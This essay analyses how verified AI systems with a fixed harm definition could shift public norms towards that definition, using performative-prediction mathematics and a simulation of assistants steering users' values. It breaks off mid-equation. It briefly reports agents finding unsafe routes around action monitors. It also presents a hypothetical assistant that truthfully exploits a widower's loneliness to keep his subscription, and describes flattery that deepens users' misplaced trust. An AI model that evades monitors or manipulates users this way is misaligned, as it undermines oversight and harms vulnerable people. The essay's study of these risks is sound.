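# How verified AI systems could entrench the definition of harm they are built on

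## What would it mean for a verified AI system to change the norms it is judged by?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification. Engineers have applied it to conventional hardware and software for decades. Some AI safety researchers want to extend it to AI, so that developers, who today can offer only test results, could prove that a system will never cause certain harms. Such a proof needs a harm definition, which is an exact, machine-checkable statement of what counts as harm for that system. The proof shows that the system meets this definition, but people outside the mathematics, including users, courts, regulators and voters, have to judge whether the definition is good.

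The people who judge a verified AI system draw on public norms, meaning what people in a society expect of one another and regard as acceptable or harmful. Widely used technology can change these norms. If millions of people deal every day with a system built on one definition of harm, they may come to expect what the system does and stop objecting to what its definition leaves out. The definition would then seem correct to them, whether or not it was correct at the start. Entrenchment is this growing acceptance of a definition because of its use rather than its merit. Nobody has observed entrenchment by a verified AI system, because as far as anyone knows no such system is in wide use.

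### What a proof covers

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a programme called Guaranteed Safe AI. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) treats this programme as the main alternative to his own scepticism about guarantees. It combines three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

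For a system S, a world model M and a specification φ, the verifier proves that everything S does satisfies φ in every situation that M allows. A proof is stronger than a test because it covers all of these situations, while a test covers only the ones somebody thought to try. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of attempts to specify and check the behaviour of agents built on large language models, gives a simple example of what φ might require, which is that authentication must come before data access. An agent's plan is a finite sequence of actions, so for any plan there is a definite answer to whether it accesses data before authentication.

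The statement holds only relative to M, and M can be wrong in small ways as well as large ones. For example, many of the tools in the 2026 competition for verifying neural networks reason as if a network computed with exact real numbers, while the computer that runs it rounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a case very close to the boundary of a property can change from violation to non-violation depending on the numerical details of the run. The part of the world being modeled here was only a processor's arithmetic, and how people respond to advice would be much harder to model correctly.

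The proof also depends on φ, the definition of harm. If the model M is wrong about the facts, an accident that it had ruled out can expose the error. But if φ omits a harm, the system can keep inflicting that harm while the proof remains valid. Only someone's conviction that the omitted treatment is harmful can count against φ, and that conviction rests on public norms, which the system may be able to change.

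### An assistant that provably never manipulates

Suppose an AI assistant has a sound proof, based on an accurate world model, that it never manipulates its users. In the proof, manipulation means stating something false or withholding a material fact that the user asked for.

Suppose a widower talks to the assistant most evenings and mentions that he is thinking of ending his subscription. The assistant reminds him that he said he had spoken to nobody else that week. It adds that many people who live alone find the first weeks without company hard, and it brings up his late wife, whose birthday is on Friday. All of this is true, and the assistant withheld no fact he asked for. He keeps the subscription. Under the definition, the assistant did not manipulate him, and the proof covers this conversation as fully as any other.

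A wider definition would probably cover the case. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people and AI systems form goals together, accepts that influence is unavoidable in that process. It uses "manipulation" only for steering a person's evaluations "while undermining their ability to recognize, inspect, contest, or redirect that influence". The widower would have had trouble recognising why Friday came up. But nobody has a mathematical account of what a given person can recognise or contest, and without one this definition cannot serve as φ. Truth and omission are closer to being machine-checkable, although deciding what counts as "material" already takes a fair amount of judgement.

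Developers are therefore under pressure to choose the narrow version before any user has met the system. The same pressure exists, harmlessly, in the verification competition. One group of its test problems comes from networks that do routine work inside databases and video streaming. Their proposers explain in the report by Ladner and colleagues that the original applications had structures that were hard to verify, and that they tailored both the networks and the specifications to suit the competition. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a developer who narrowed a definition of manipulation in the same way would be deciding, for convenience, which users have grounds for complaint.

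Automatic translation does not yet solve the problem. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. They call specification the bottleneck of the field.

### How the public could come round

The route from a narrow definition to public approval of it has four steps.

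1. Many people use the assistant, or deal with businesses that use it.
2. They get used to truthful appeals to fear and loneliness, come to expect them, and perhaps make such appeals themselves.
3. Enough people change in this way for the norm to move, and somebody who complains about such an appeal now seems oversensitive.
4. Someone asks the public whether the definition captures what manipulation is, and the public agrees that it does.

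Suppose that 40 per cent of people endorse the definition in the year the assistant appears and 75 per cent endorse the same definition ten years later (the figures are invented). The percentages would be the same whether people had learned from experience that their early worries were overblown, in which case the added support is deserved, or had simply got used to the treatment.

Any of the steps can fail, but the step from expectation to approval looks especially uncertain. Social psychologists distinguish a descriptive norm, which is a belief about what people commonly do, from an injunctive norm, which is a belief about what people approve or disapprove of. People can resent a practice even when it is universal. Wide use of the assistant would change the descriptive norm almost by definition, but the injunctive norm might stay the same, or people might come to disapprove of the practice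 more strongly.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Wide use is the easiest to support, if unverified systems can stand in for verified ones. Dantas and colleagues note that agents built on language models are already in use in software engineering, healthcare and customer service. On changed behaviour and expectations, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI systems help shape what people attend to, value and want, but that most alignment research treats preferences as fixed and external to the system. This is an argument about what to expect, while measurements come from experiments that record people's moral judgements before and after they talk with a language model. The best evidence on changed public norms is older and mostly unrelated to AI, since it concerns how opinion responds when an authority sets a standard. There is hardly any direct evidence for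 the last step, in which people approve of a definition because of its use. The case for that step has to rest on mathematical models and on philosophical argument about how much people's approval can justify a definition that has shaped their judgement.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a related feedback loop. In the model, one AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person takes private measurements and reports a belief to the AI, which pools the beliefs and sends the result back to everyone. Each person treats that result as independent evidence even though it includes their own opinion, so their opinion counts twice, and again in every later round. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group settles on a false answer with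 growing confidence. Otherwise, it finds the true one. With a hundred people and one AI, weights slightly above 0.1 on both sides produce the error.

A fixed harm definition does not fit this loop. It learns nothing from users, so λ₁ is zero and the threshold is out of reach whatever the size of the crowd. If the public comes round to such a definition, the double counting that drives the model cannot be the reason. The definition stays put and the people do all the moving. (The model also assumes a true answer that everybody can measure, and a norm about manipulation may have none.)

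The same researchers studied logs of real conversations with GPT models and found sudden, lasting drops in the conceptual diversity of what users wrote after new versions were released, along with some increases. These findings are relevant to whether users' behaviour changes, but what people type to a chatbot is quite different from what they will tolerate from one.

The problem can also develop more slowly, without anyone's view changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines systems that treat a particular set of values as a fixed target, or that keep aligning themselves with their users' past preferences. Values change between generations and as conditions change, and the paper warns that wide adoption of systems tied to past preferences could slow these changes by anchoring people to values that are becoming obsolete. Suppose opinion was about to turn against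 exploiting loneliness to make sales, as it has against other sales practices, but daily exposure to the assistant held it back. Annual surveys would show no change, so someone looking for entrenchment as a rise in approval would miss it.

### Performative target shift and value lock-in

The closest existing term for this problem is Großmann's "performative target shift", the possibility that an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values people will later use to evaluate it. For example, Großmann suggests that long contact with AI systems might make society more willing to let them act on their own. The word "performative" comes from performative prediction, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes as the study of models whose predictions help bring about what they predict.

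Großmann, a computer scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, gives target shift as one of several reasons to think that alignment has no single well-defined target. He presents it as a possibility and does not estimate its size. The term covers shifts in any direction, so a public that came to loathe truthful appeals to loneliness after ten years of them would also have undergone a target shift. Entrenchment is the special case in which the public's values move towards the definition, or stay near it when they would otherwise have moved away, for reasons unrelated to its merit. This case deserves separate attention because it looks like success, whereas everybody can see that there is a problem when the public turns against a definition.

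If entrenchment went far enough, it would become value lock-in, a state in which one set of values is dominant and very hard to change. Writers on the long-term future often define the term more strictly. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Value lock-in* reserves it for a state in which nobody can change the values that will shape the far future of life from Earth. The research organisation Forethought finds the emphasis on impossibility unhelpful. In some of the central cases in its *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), those with power could change course but never do.

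That suggests two kinds of lock-in. In enforced lock-in, someone or something prevents change. Forethought describes how a dominant power could do this for a constitution by aligning an advanced AI to it, giving the AI control of the police and army, storing copies of the AI in several places, and periodically reloading the original to check that its successors have not drifted. In quiet lock-in, nobody has to prevent change because nobody wants it. The same essay describes a hypothetical dictatorship that needs no surveillance because its rulers have designed their subjects to endorse it sincerely. A milder form needs no dictator. In a passage from his book *What We Owe the Future*, reproduced in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the philosopher William MacAskill observes that if the world converged on one value system, there would be "much less pressure on those values to change over time".

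The proof holds a verified assistant to φ, its formal definition of harm. This resembles enforcement, but the proof binds nobody else. The developer could adopt a new definition next year and pay to have the system verified against it, and the public remains free to object. If the old definition survives under those conditions, it does so because people have stopped objecting to it.

The comparison has limits. Forethought's contented subjects are designed, whereas users of an assistant have relatives, novels, foreign newspapers and rival products that keep up the pressure MacAskill has in mind. A definition of manipulation is also only one small part of a society's values. Any realistic entrenchment would be local and a matter of degree, though it could be a serious fault long before it amounted to lock-in.

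### Verified AI and written rules in 2026

All of this assumes a system that does not exist. The systems researchers can verify today are smaller, and the properties they verify are narrow.

Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem "despite significant efforts over the last years". Their 2026 competition included 3,618 problems on 553 networks. In a typical problem, a tool must determine whether a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a tiny distance of a given one. The closest to an industrial case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that researchers trained to stand in for the large lookup tables of a real collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but its inclusion shows only that someone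 posed a problem about it, and a tool that runs out of time on that problem scores nothing.

Verification benchmarks include transformers, the type of network behind language models, but only very small ones. The transformers in one benchmark have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and were deliberately kept shallow and narrow because larger ones are so hard to verify. The benchmark closest to language is a sentence classifier with 4,000 parameters. Large language models have many billions, and "does not manipulate" is a far more complicated property than "does not change its answer when a few pixels change".

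Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and conclude that no system gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a language-model agent's whole plan. The most mature substitute is a monitor that checks each action just before the agent takes it. In one study of household agents, monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65 per cent. In another, on agents handling customer transactions, monitoring blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but because the agents found other unsafe routes, they still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The reviewers give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest rating for certainty, so these figures could change a good deal with further work.

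Verification also has theoretical limits. Großmann collects results showing that even simple properties of common networks are computationally hard to verify in the worst case, and that no general verification procedure can exist for sufficiently expressive programs. He grants that worst-case results don't rule out success with restricted systems. Progress could also be faster than it has been so far. Two people at Stony Brook University, working with an AI coding assistant, took two months to build the tool that placed second in the 2026 competition.

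The large AI assistants that people use have rules about harm, but those rules are written in prose. In the training method known as Constitutional AI, a model learns from feedback that another model generates using written principles. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, in May 2024 and revised it several times in 2025. Hazard lists are closer to a fixed definition, because responses can be sorted into their categories and counted. The AILuminate benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, for example, launched in late 2024 with twelve hazard categories. But a trained evaluator model classifies each response as a violation or not, and that classification is a statistical estimate.

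Proofs and rules that the public has views on therefore exist, but not yet in the same system as the imagined case requires. The proofs are about pixels and flight angles in small networks, which the public has no view on. Large assistants have rules about manipulation, a subject many people have views on, but no proofs that they follow those rules. Developers also change the rules often, in OpenAI's case more than once a year, which gives people little time to get used to any one version. A developer that had invested in proving that its system follows a rule would have a reason to change that rule less often.

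## How can a definition that never changes come to fit public judgement better?

Developers usually improve a model's fit to the world by changing the model. If the developer of a verified system leaves its harm definition unchanged, the definition can come to fit public judgement better only if public judgement changes. Most of the mathematics for this case comes from the theory of performative prediction, although that theory was developed with changing models in mind.

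The theory concerns predictions that affect their own accuracy. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If a navigation app predicts a clear road, drivers take that road and it fills up. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes the answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Suppose that publishing a forecast ŷ leads to the outcome R(ŷ), where both are between 0 and 1. For any continuous R, at least one forecast comes true after publication, because an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

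### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought this problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model, and they call D the distribution map. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ, so the choice of model has no effect on the data.

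A loss function ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model θ does on a data point Z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The model appears twice in this formula, once as the thing being scored and once as a cause of the data. Decoupled performative risk separates the two roles:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

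To measure it, one deploys θ, collects the data that follow, and scores θ′ on them.

A model θ is performatively stable if no rival does better on the data that θ produces, that is, if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) for every θ′. It is performatively optimal if no rival does better when each model is scored on the data it would itself produce, that is, if PR(θ) ≤ PR(θ′) for every θ′. The rivals' scores are much harder to find out in the second case.

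Perdomo and colleagues use biased coins to show that the two can differ. Each coin carries a mark X, either +1 or −1. A forecaster announces that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θX, and the coin then lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX. The term μX is the coin's natural bias, and εθX is the extra bias that the announcement causes. The forecaster chooses θ, aiming to minimize the average squared error.

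For θ to be stable, the announced chance must equal the chance it brings about, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). The optimal θ minimizes the average squared error, 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which gives θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The two values agree only if ε is zero, meaning the forecast has no effect.

When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a forecaster who ignores the feedback announces a 70 per cent chance of heads for a coin marked +1, and the coin then lands heads 74 per cent of the time. The stable forecaster announces 75 per cent and is exactly right. The optimal forecaster announces 83 per cent, and the coin lands heads 77 per cent of the time. That forecast is wrong, but its average squared error is lower than the stable forecast's (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable. "Optimal" here means only that the loss is as small as possible, without considering whether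 it is good for coins to be more biased.

### When repeated retraining converges

In practice, developers respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version called repeated risk minimisation, in which the developer finds the model with the lowest loss on the latest data, deploys it, collects new data and starts again. A model is stable if this procedure returns it unchanged. In the coin example, the announced figures are 70, 74, 74.8 and so on, approaching 75 per cent.

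Retraining is certain to converge to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The number ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. The distributions that two models produce differ by at most ε times the difference between the models, where the distance between distributions is how far, on average, one would have to shift probability to turn one into the other. The number β limits how strongly a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and γ is the least curvature that the loss has around its minimum. When the data change, the best model can move further if β is high or γ is low. Each round of retraining leaves the model at most εβ/γ times as far from the stable model as it was before. This bound guarantees that the distance shrinks only if people react weakly enough to a change in the model that the next change is smaller than the last.

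The theorem needs all its assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which the outcome is 0 when θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Retraining then switches θ between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. When the assumptions do hold, and the loss also changes only gradually with the data, stable and optimal models are within a constant times ε of each other.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) considers learning methods with "no regret", meaning that their average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. If a developer runs such a method and then picks at random among the models it produced, the mixture is close to stable however people react, so the earlier limits on their responses are not needed. In the jumping example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest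 brings the model ever closer to 1/2, which happens to be the optimum. This explains why many common learning methods avoid runaway feedback, but the result does not apply to a fixed harm definition, because such a definition does not learn from new data.

### The definition stays and the public moves

For a verified system, θ is the harm definition, which never changes, and the data are people's verdicts on what the system does. People could judge the widower's conversation with his assistant differently in the tenth year than in the first, even if every word were the same. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related case called outcome performativity, in which predictions change the outcomes but not the inputs. One of its examples is a school system that predicts which students may fail to graduate and gives them extra help.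 The technical definition also requires that each outcome depend only on the prediction for that one case. This is a reasonable simplification for students but a poor one for norms, since what people think of one conversation depends on the many others they have had or heard about.

The simplest version of the problem needs only two numbers. The example below is original, uses invented figures, and does not come from the literature on performative prediction.

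Suppose a number represents where the line between acceptable persuasion and manipulation falls. The definition's line is at 0. Before deployment, the public's line is at 1, so the public considers some treatment manipulative that the definition permits. The loss is the squared difference between the two numbers, which starts at 1.

Suppose first that deployment moves the public once, by a share s of the distance to the definition, which is at 0. With s = 0.3, the public's threshold falls from 1 to 0.7, so the squared error falls from 1 to 0.49. The unchanged definition now fits better, but it is not stable, because a definition at 0.7 would fit the new public perfectly. The definition at 0 is the best fit to the public it has produced only if s = 1, when the public moves the whole way. At s = 1 the same is true of any definition, however arbitrary.

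Retraining would have had a different result. If the developer updates the definition each year to match the public, and the public always settles 30 per cent of the way from its original threshold to the current definition, the definition moves from 0 to 0.7, then to 0.91, then to 0.973, and tends to 1, the public's original threshold. For squared error, β and γ are equal and the sensitivity ε is s, so repeated updates converge to the original norm whenever 0 ≤ s < 1. Freezing the definition removes this correction, so the gap narrows only because the public has moved towards the definition.

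Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, provide another way to read s. They divide the data into a part that responds to the model and a part that does not:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t.

Here α_t is the share of people the model cannot affect at time t, and P_t is the distribution of that share. Suppose that 70 per cent of people never respond to the assistant and stay at 1, while the other 30 per cent adopt its definition completely. The average threshold is again 0.7, and it cannot reach 0 as long as some people are unaffected. Unaffected people also make retraining safer. Lee and Zrnic show that the convergence condition relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest unaffected share at any time, so when the model cannot affect nearly everyone, retraining converges under almost any strength of reaction.

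Suppose instead that the shift accumulates, with the public closing 10 per cent of the remaining distance to the definition each year. The disagreement after t years is then 0.9 to the power t. After one year it is 0.9, so the public has moved less than it did in the one-time shift, but by the fourth year it has moved further. The disagreement falls to about 0.35 after ten years and 0.12 after twenty, and it tends to zero. The average would follow the same path if each person switched completely in a single step, with one in ten of the remaining dissenters switching each year. A survey in year ten would then find about two-thirds of the public fully agreeing with the definition and the rest fully disagreeing.

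Both versions assume that the public moves towards the definition. If people reacted against it, s would be negative, and if the shift accumulated, the public would move further away every year. The algebra allows either sign, so only evidence about people can settle which is correct. The size of s is also an open question, and is related to performative power, which measures how far a system's operator can change the people the system acts on.

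### Why memory makes the difference

A yearly shift of 10 per cent is weaker at first than a single shift of 30 per cent, but it ends in full agreement because each shift starts from the threshold left by the previous one. In the one-time example, the public always reacts from its original threshold of 1, so using the same definition for a second year, or a fiftieth, changes nothing further. The standard theory generally works this way, and Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the population reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. In the cumulative example, people react from 0.9 in the second year and from 0.81 in the third. A child who grows up with the assistant never held the original threshold.

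Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, built this kind of memory into the theory. They replace the distribution map with a transition map Tr, which takes both the deployed model and the current state of the population:

d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t).

The paper's motivating example is a bank whose loan applicants adjust their finances to its latest criteria, starting from wherever the previous criteria left them. Most of the paper is about retraining, where memory makes convergence harder. The standard condition ε < γ/β no longer guarantees convergence, and in one example retraining converges without memory but diverges with it.

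One of their results, which they prove mainly to define a model's long-run loss, applies directly to a frozen definition. If Tr is a contraction, meaning that two different populations exposed to the same model become more alike at every step, then repeatedly deploying one unchanging model drives the population to a single final distribution. That distribution depends only on the model, whatever the starting population.

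The cumulative example satisfies this condition. Its transition map multiplies the public's threshold by 0.9 and adds 0.1 times the definition's, so the difference between any two publics shrinks by a tenth each year. Publics that began at 1, at 5, or in agreement with the definition would all end at 0. Eventually, nobody could tell from people's judgements where their public had started.

Memory is not enough for this, however. Brown and colleagues also describe a geometric decay response, in which a fixed fraction δ of the population moves to D(θ) at each step and the rest stays where it was. If D(θ) is itself only a partial response, the population slowly approaches it and goes no further. Suppose that people adjust at 10 per cent a year, towards a disagreement of 0.7 rather than 0. After ten years the disagreement is about 0.8, and it never falls below 0.7.

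| Years after deployment | Disagreement after a one-time shift of 30% | Disagreement when the whole gap closes by 10% a year | Disagreement after a gradual shift towards 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Long run | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

So the crux is whether people keep some reference point of their own. If each year's norm is simply last year's norm with a further step towards the definition, the original norm drops out of the calculation. If something holds people to it, such as a religion, a profession's code or the experience of being hurt, the movement stops short. A group that never moves has the same effect. With a fifth of the public permanently at 1 and the rest closing 10 per cent of their gap each year, the average disagreement is 0.48 after ten years and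 tends to 0.2. (Models of whole populations, in which people also influence one another, can behave differently again.)

Lee and Zrnic (2026) allow the unaffected part of the population to drift for reasons unrelated to the assistant. If a scandal or a new law changed those people's judgements, the definition could come to fit public judgement better or worse even if the assistant did nothing. Farina and Perdomo (2026) allow the data to depend in any way on the entire history of deployed models. They call a sequence of models stable if its average loss exceeds that of the best fixed model in hindsight by at most a gap that shrinks to zero over time.

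In the one-time case, the frozen definition fails the stability test because it has a squared error of 0.49 every year, when a definition at 0.7 would have had none. In the cumulative case it passes, because its squared errors over all future years add up to less than 4.3, so its average loss shrinks towards zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that learners can achieve stability by adapting to their data. The frozen definition achieves it without adapting, because public judgement has moved towards the definition.

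### How little a good fit proves

Good agreement between a definition and the public, measured after the definition has been in wide use, is therefore weak evidence that the definition was right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk in a way that makes the point precisely. Let φ be whatever was in place before the new model. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

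where Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of θ on data from D. The first term is the model's loss in the world as it was, and reducing it is what they call learning. The bracket is the change in loss that comes from changing the world, which they call steering. In the cumulative example, the definition's squared error falls from 1 to 0.12 in ten years. The learning term is still 1, because the definition fits the original public exactly as badly as it ever did. The whole improvement of 0.88 is steering.

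A survey in year ten is not enough to separate the terms. Researchers could use it to check for stability, by finding the definition that best fits current opinion and comparing it with the one in force. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs". Data gathered under one model are of little help in judging how a different model would have performed, because that model would have changed the world in a different way.

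Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a predictor can pass such a check and still be the worst choice. Its predictions can match the outcomes they cause so closely that no statistical test on the data exposes a fault, even though it has the highest performative risk of any predictor available. Suppose that people do whatever a forecast calls more likely, and toss a coin when it gives even odds. A forecaster who announces 50 per cent for everybody is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one person from another. Announcing 100 per cent for everybody would have been right every time. An observer who saw only the first forecaster's record would, in Perdomo's phrase, take it for "just a great predictor" with no influence on events. Perdomo uses this worst case to show what is possible, and does not claim that real predictors are often this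 bad.

An analyst can try to correct for the steering by working backwards from today's disagreement, but if the shift is cumulative, the errors grow every year. If the shift happened once and s is known to be 0.3, a disagreement of 0.7 today implies a disagreement of 1 at the start, and a survey error of 0.05 becomes an error of about 0.07 in the estimate. After thirty years of a cumulative shift at 10 per cent, the analyst has to multiply today's disagreement by nearly 24, and the same survey error becomes an error of about 1.2, which is larger than the original disagreement. The estimate also depends heavily on the rate. A disagreement of 0.2 in year ten implies a starting disagreement of about 0.33 if the public closed 5 per cent of the gap each year, and about 1.02 if it closed 15 per cent.

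Nobody knows the rate, so the 10 per cent in the example could be far too high or too low, and for some norms the right figure may be zero. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map by deploying different models and observing how each one changes the population. Experiments in the field use invented distributions, or real data with an invented reaction added. Kehrenberg and colleagues also point out that the time people take to react varies from hours for drivers to years for borrowers.

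A survey of users would also leave a gap in the evidence. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies systems that observe outcomes only for the cases they accept. A bank, for example, learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have. The paper shows that retraining on the accepted cases alone can mislead the developer and undermine the guarantee of convergence. A harm definition similarly limits what users experience. They can judge the assistant's truthful appeals to loneliness because they encounter them. But if the definition also forbids some kind of white lie that most people would have welcomed, users never encounter it, so nothing prompts them to object to the ban.

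Even a perfect reconstruction would recover only what the public thought before deployment. In the example, the public's threshold started at 1 and the definition's at 0, but the algebra does not establish that 1 is correct.

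## How far could public norms move towards a fixed definition?

The examples so far assumed that the public moves towards the definition by a certain amount each year, and they included no opposing influence. In practice, people also learn from one another and from their own experience, and either could stop the movement well short of the definition. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero, Google DeepMind, July 2026) includes both in a simulated population where everyone has a personal AI assistant. The assistants learn their users' values, but turning off that learning makes the simulation a model of a fixed definition of harm.

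### How the model works

The model tracks a user's values (V), the assistant's estimate of them (M), and the normative environment (E), which is the set of values that would serve the user best under present conditions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero think of norms as solutions to coordination problems, so a person whose values are far from E fares badly in society. In the simulations, each of the three is a list of 60 numbers, 40 for values that concern everybody and 20 for values that matter only within a local group. As in the earlier examples, one number is enough for manipulation. V is then where a person draws the line, M is where the assistant draws it, and E is the line that works best in society as it is.

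At each step the assistant moves its estimate some way towards the user:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t).

The user's values change for four reasons, one for each term after V(t):

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M − V) + w_learn(E − V) + w_soc(V̄ − V) + w_explore × noise.

The assistant draws the user towards M, experience towards E, and neighbours in the user's social network towards their average, V̄. The noise represents the user's own experiments with new values.

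| Parameter | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| α | How strongly the assistant moves its user's values towards M | 0.1 |
| λ | How fast the assistant's estimate catches up with the user | 0.1 |
| w_learn | How fast people learn from the environment | 0.05 |
| w_soc | How strongly neighbours influence one another | 0.05 |
| w_explore | Size of the random changes in a person's values | 0.001 |
| δ | How far the environment drifts at each step | 0.002 |
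| β | How much a person loses by having values far from E | 2 |
| γ | How quickly people stop using an assistant that does not match them | 5 |

The paper calls α "alignment strength", but acknowledges that the term is unusual and that α could equally be called a kind of AI influence. Two other settings determine the number of local groups and who is connected to whom. At each step, the environment also has a fixed probability of jumping by much more than its usual drift. A standard run has 1,000 people and lasts 10,000 steps.

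The parameters β and γ affect how well people do. A person with values V gets a utility of exp(−β(V − E)²), which is 1 when V equals E and falls towards 0 as they separate. People also delegate some of their affairs to the assistant, which acts on M instead of V. The share they delegate is

P = exp(−γ(V − M)²),

so they rely on the assistant more when its values resemble their own.

### What happens when the assistant lags behind

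Suppose that the environment moves at a constant speed v. The user's values end up moving at the same speed but some distance behind, and Tomašev and colleagues show that this distance is

v(α + λ)/(λ × w_learn).

Without AI influence (α = 0) and with the other settings at their defaults, people lag 20 steps behind the environment because learning takes time. The lag grows to 40 steps at the default α of 0.1 and to 120 steps at α = 0.5. The assistant's estimate is a kind of average of the user's past values, so it keeps drawing the user back towards them. A faster-learning assistant does less damage, but in this model the total loss, counting both the user's own affairs and the delegated ones, provably rises with every increase in α.

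The pattern is the same after sudden changes. In one set of simulations, the researchers moved the environment by 0.8 in a random direction and counted the steps until average utility regained 90 per cent of its earlier level. Recovery took longer at higher α, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In a smaller experiment, they moved the environment by 1.5 at step 30 of a 150-step run. The population with α = 0.1 soon recovered, while the one with α = 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily.

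Tomašev and colleagues describe that second population as trapped, but they also prove that in their model the effect of any single shock eventually dies away. The rate equation in their proof implies that, with the other parameters at their defaults, the slow part of the gap halves about every 14 steps when α is 0, 32 when α is 0.1 and 89 when α is 0.5. The run lasted only 120 steps after the shock, so the population may have been recovering too slowly for the recovery to show.

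The paper's "trust trap" is a different problem, which arises because the formula for P compares the user with the assistant and leaves out the environment. Under steady drift, the gap between user and assistant (V and M) settles at v/λ, which does not depend on α. If the environment moves 0.002 per step in a straight line, that gap is 0.02 and people delegate 99.8 per cent of what they could. If α then rises from 0.1 to 0.5, people end up three times as far behind the environment (0.24 instead of 0.08). They still delegate 99.8 per cent, because the assistant falls behind with them and so seems just as trustworthy.

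Flattery makes the trap harder to escape. The paper represents flattery by a number s between 0 and 1 that shrinks the mismatch people perceive, so P becomes exp(−γ(1 − s)(V − M)²). A mismatch of 0.5 would normally cut delegation to 29 per cent, but only to 78 per cent when s = 0.8.

So far the environment has moved independently of what people think. In an extension of the model, institutions respond to public opinion:

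change in E = v_exo + κ(V̄ − E).

Here v_exo is the speed at which outside forces such as technology push the environment, V̄ is now the average over the whole population, and κ is the rate at which institutions adjust to it. People who lag behind now hold the environment back too, which the authors call "double stagnation". The environment's speed settles at

v_exo / [1 + (κ/w_learn)(1 + α/λ)].

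With κ = 0.01, the environment moves at 83 per cent of v_exo when α is 0, since even unassisted people lag a little. It moves at 71 per cent when α is 0.1 and at 45 per cent when α is 0.5. As λ approaches zero, so does the speed, which means an assistant that never learned would eventually halt this kind of social change.

### When every assistant shares a constitution

The developers of large assistants also give them values that do not come from the user. An appendix to the paper represents these values as a fixed point C, a constitution that all assistants share, and the assistant's estimate now moves towards both the user and C:

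change in M = λ(V − M) + w_const(C − M).

M settles somewhere between the two. Its effect on the user is the same as that of a direct pull towards C, with strength

α_const = α × w_const/(λ + w_const).

If w_const and λ are both 0.1, for example, half of α's default strength works in favour of the constitution, so α_const is 0.05.

Tomašev and colleagues apply this to two groups that live in different conditions. The best values for one group are at +1 and for the other at −1, and the constitution is at 0. The first group settles at

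V = w_learn/(w_learn + α_const + 2w_soc),

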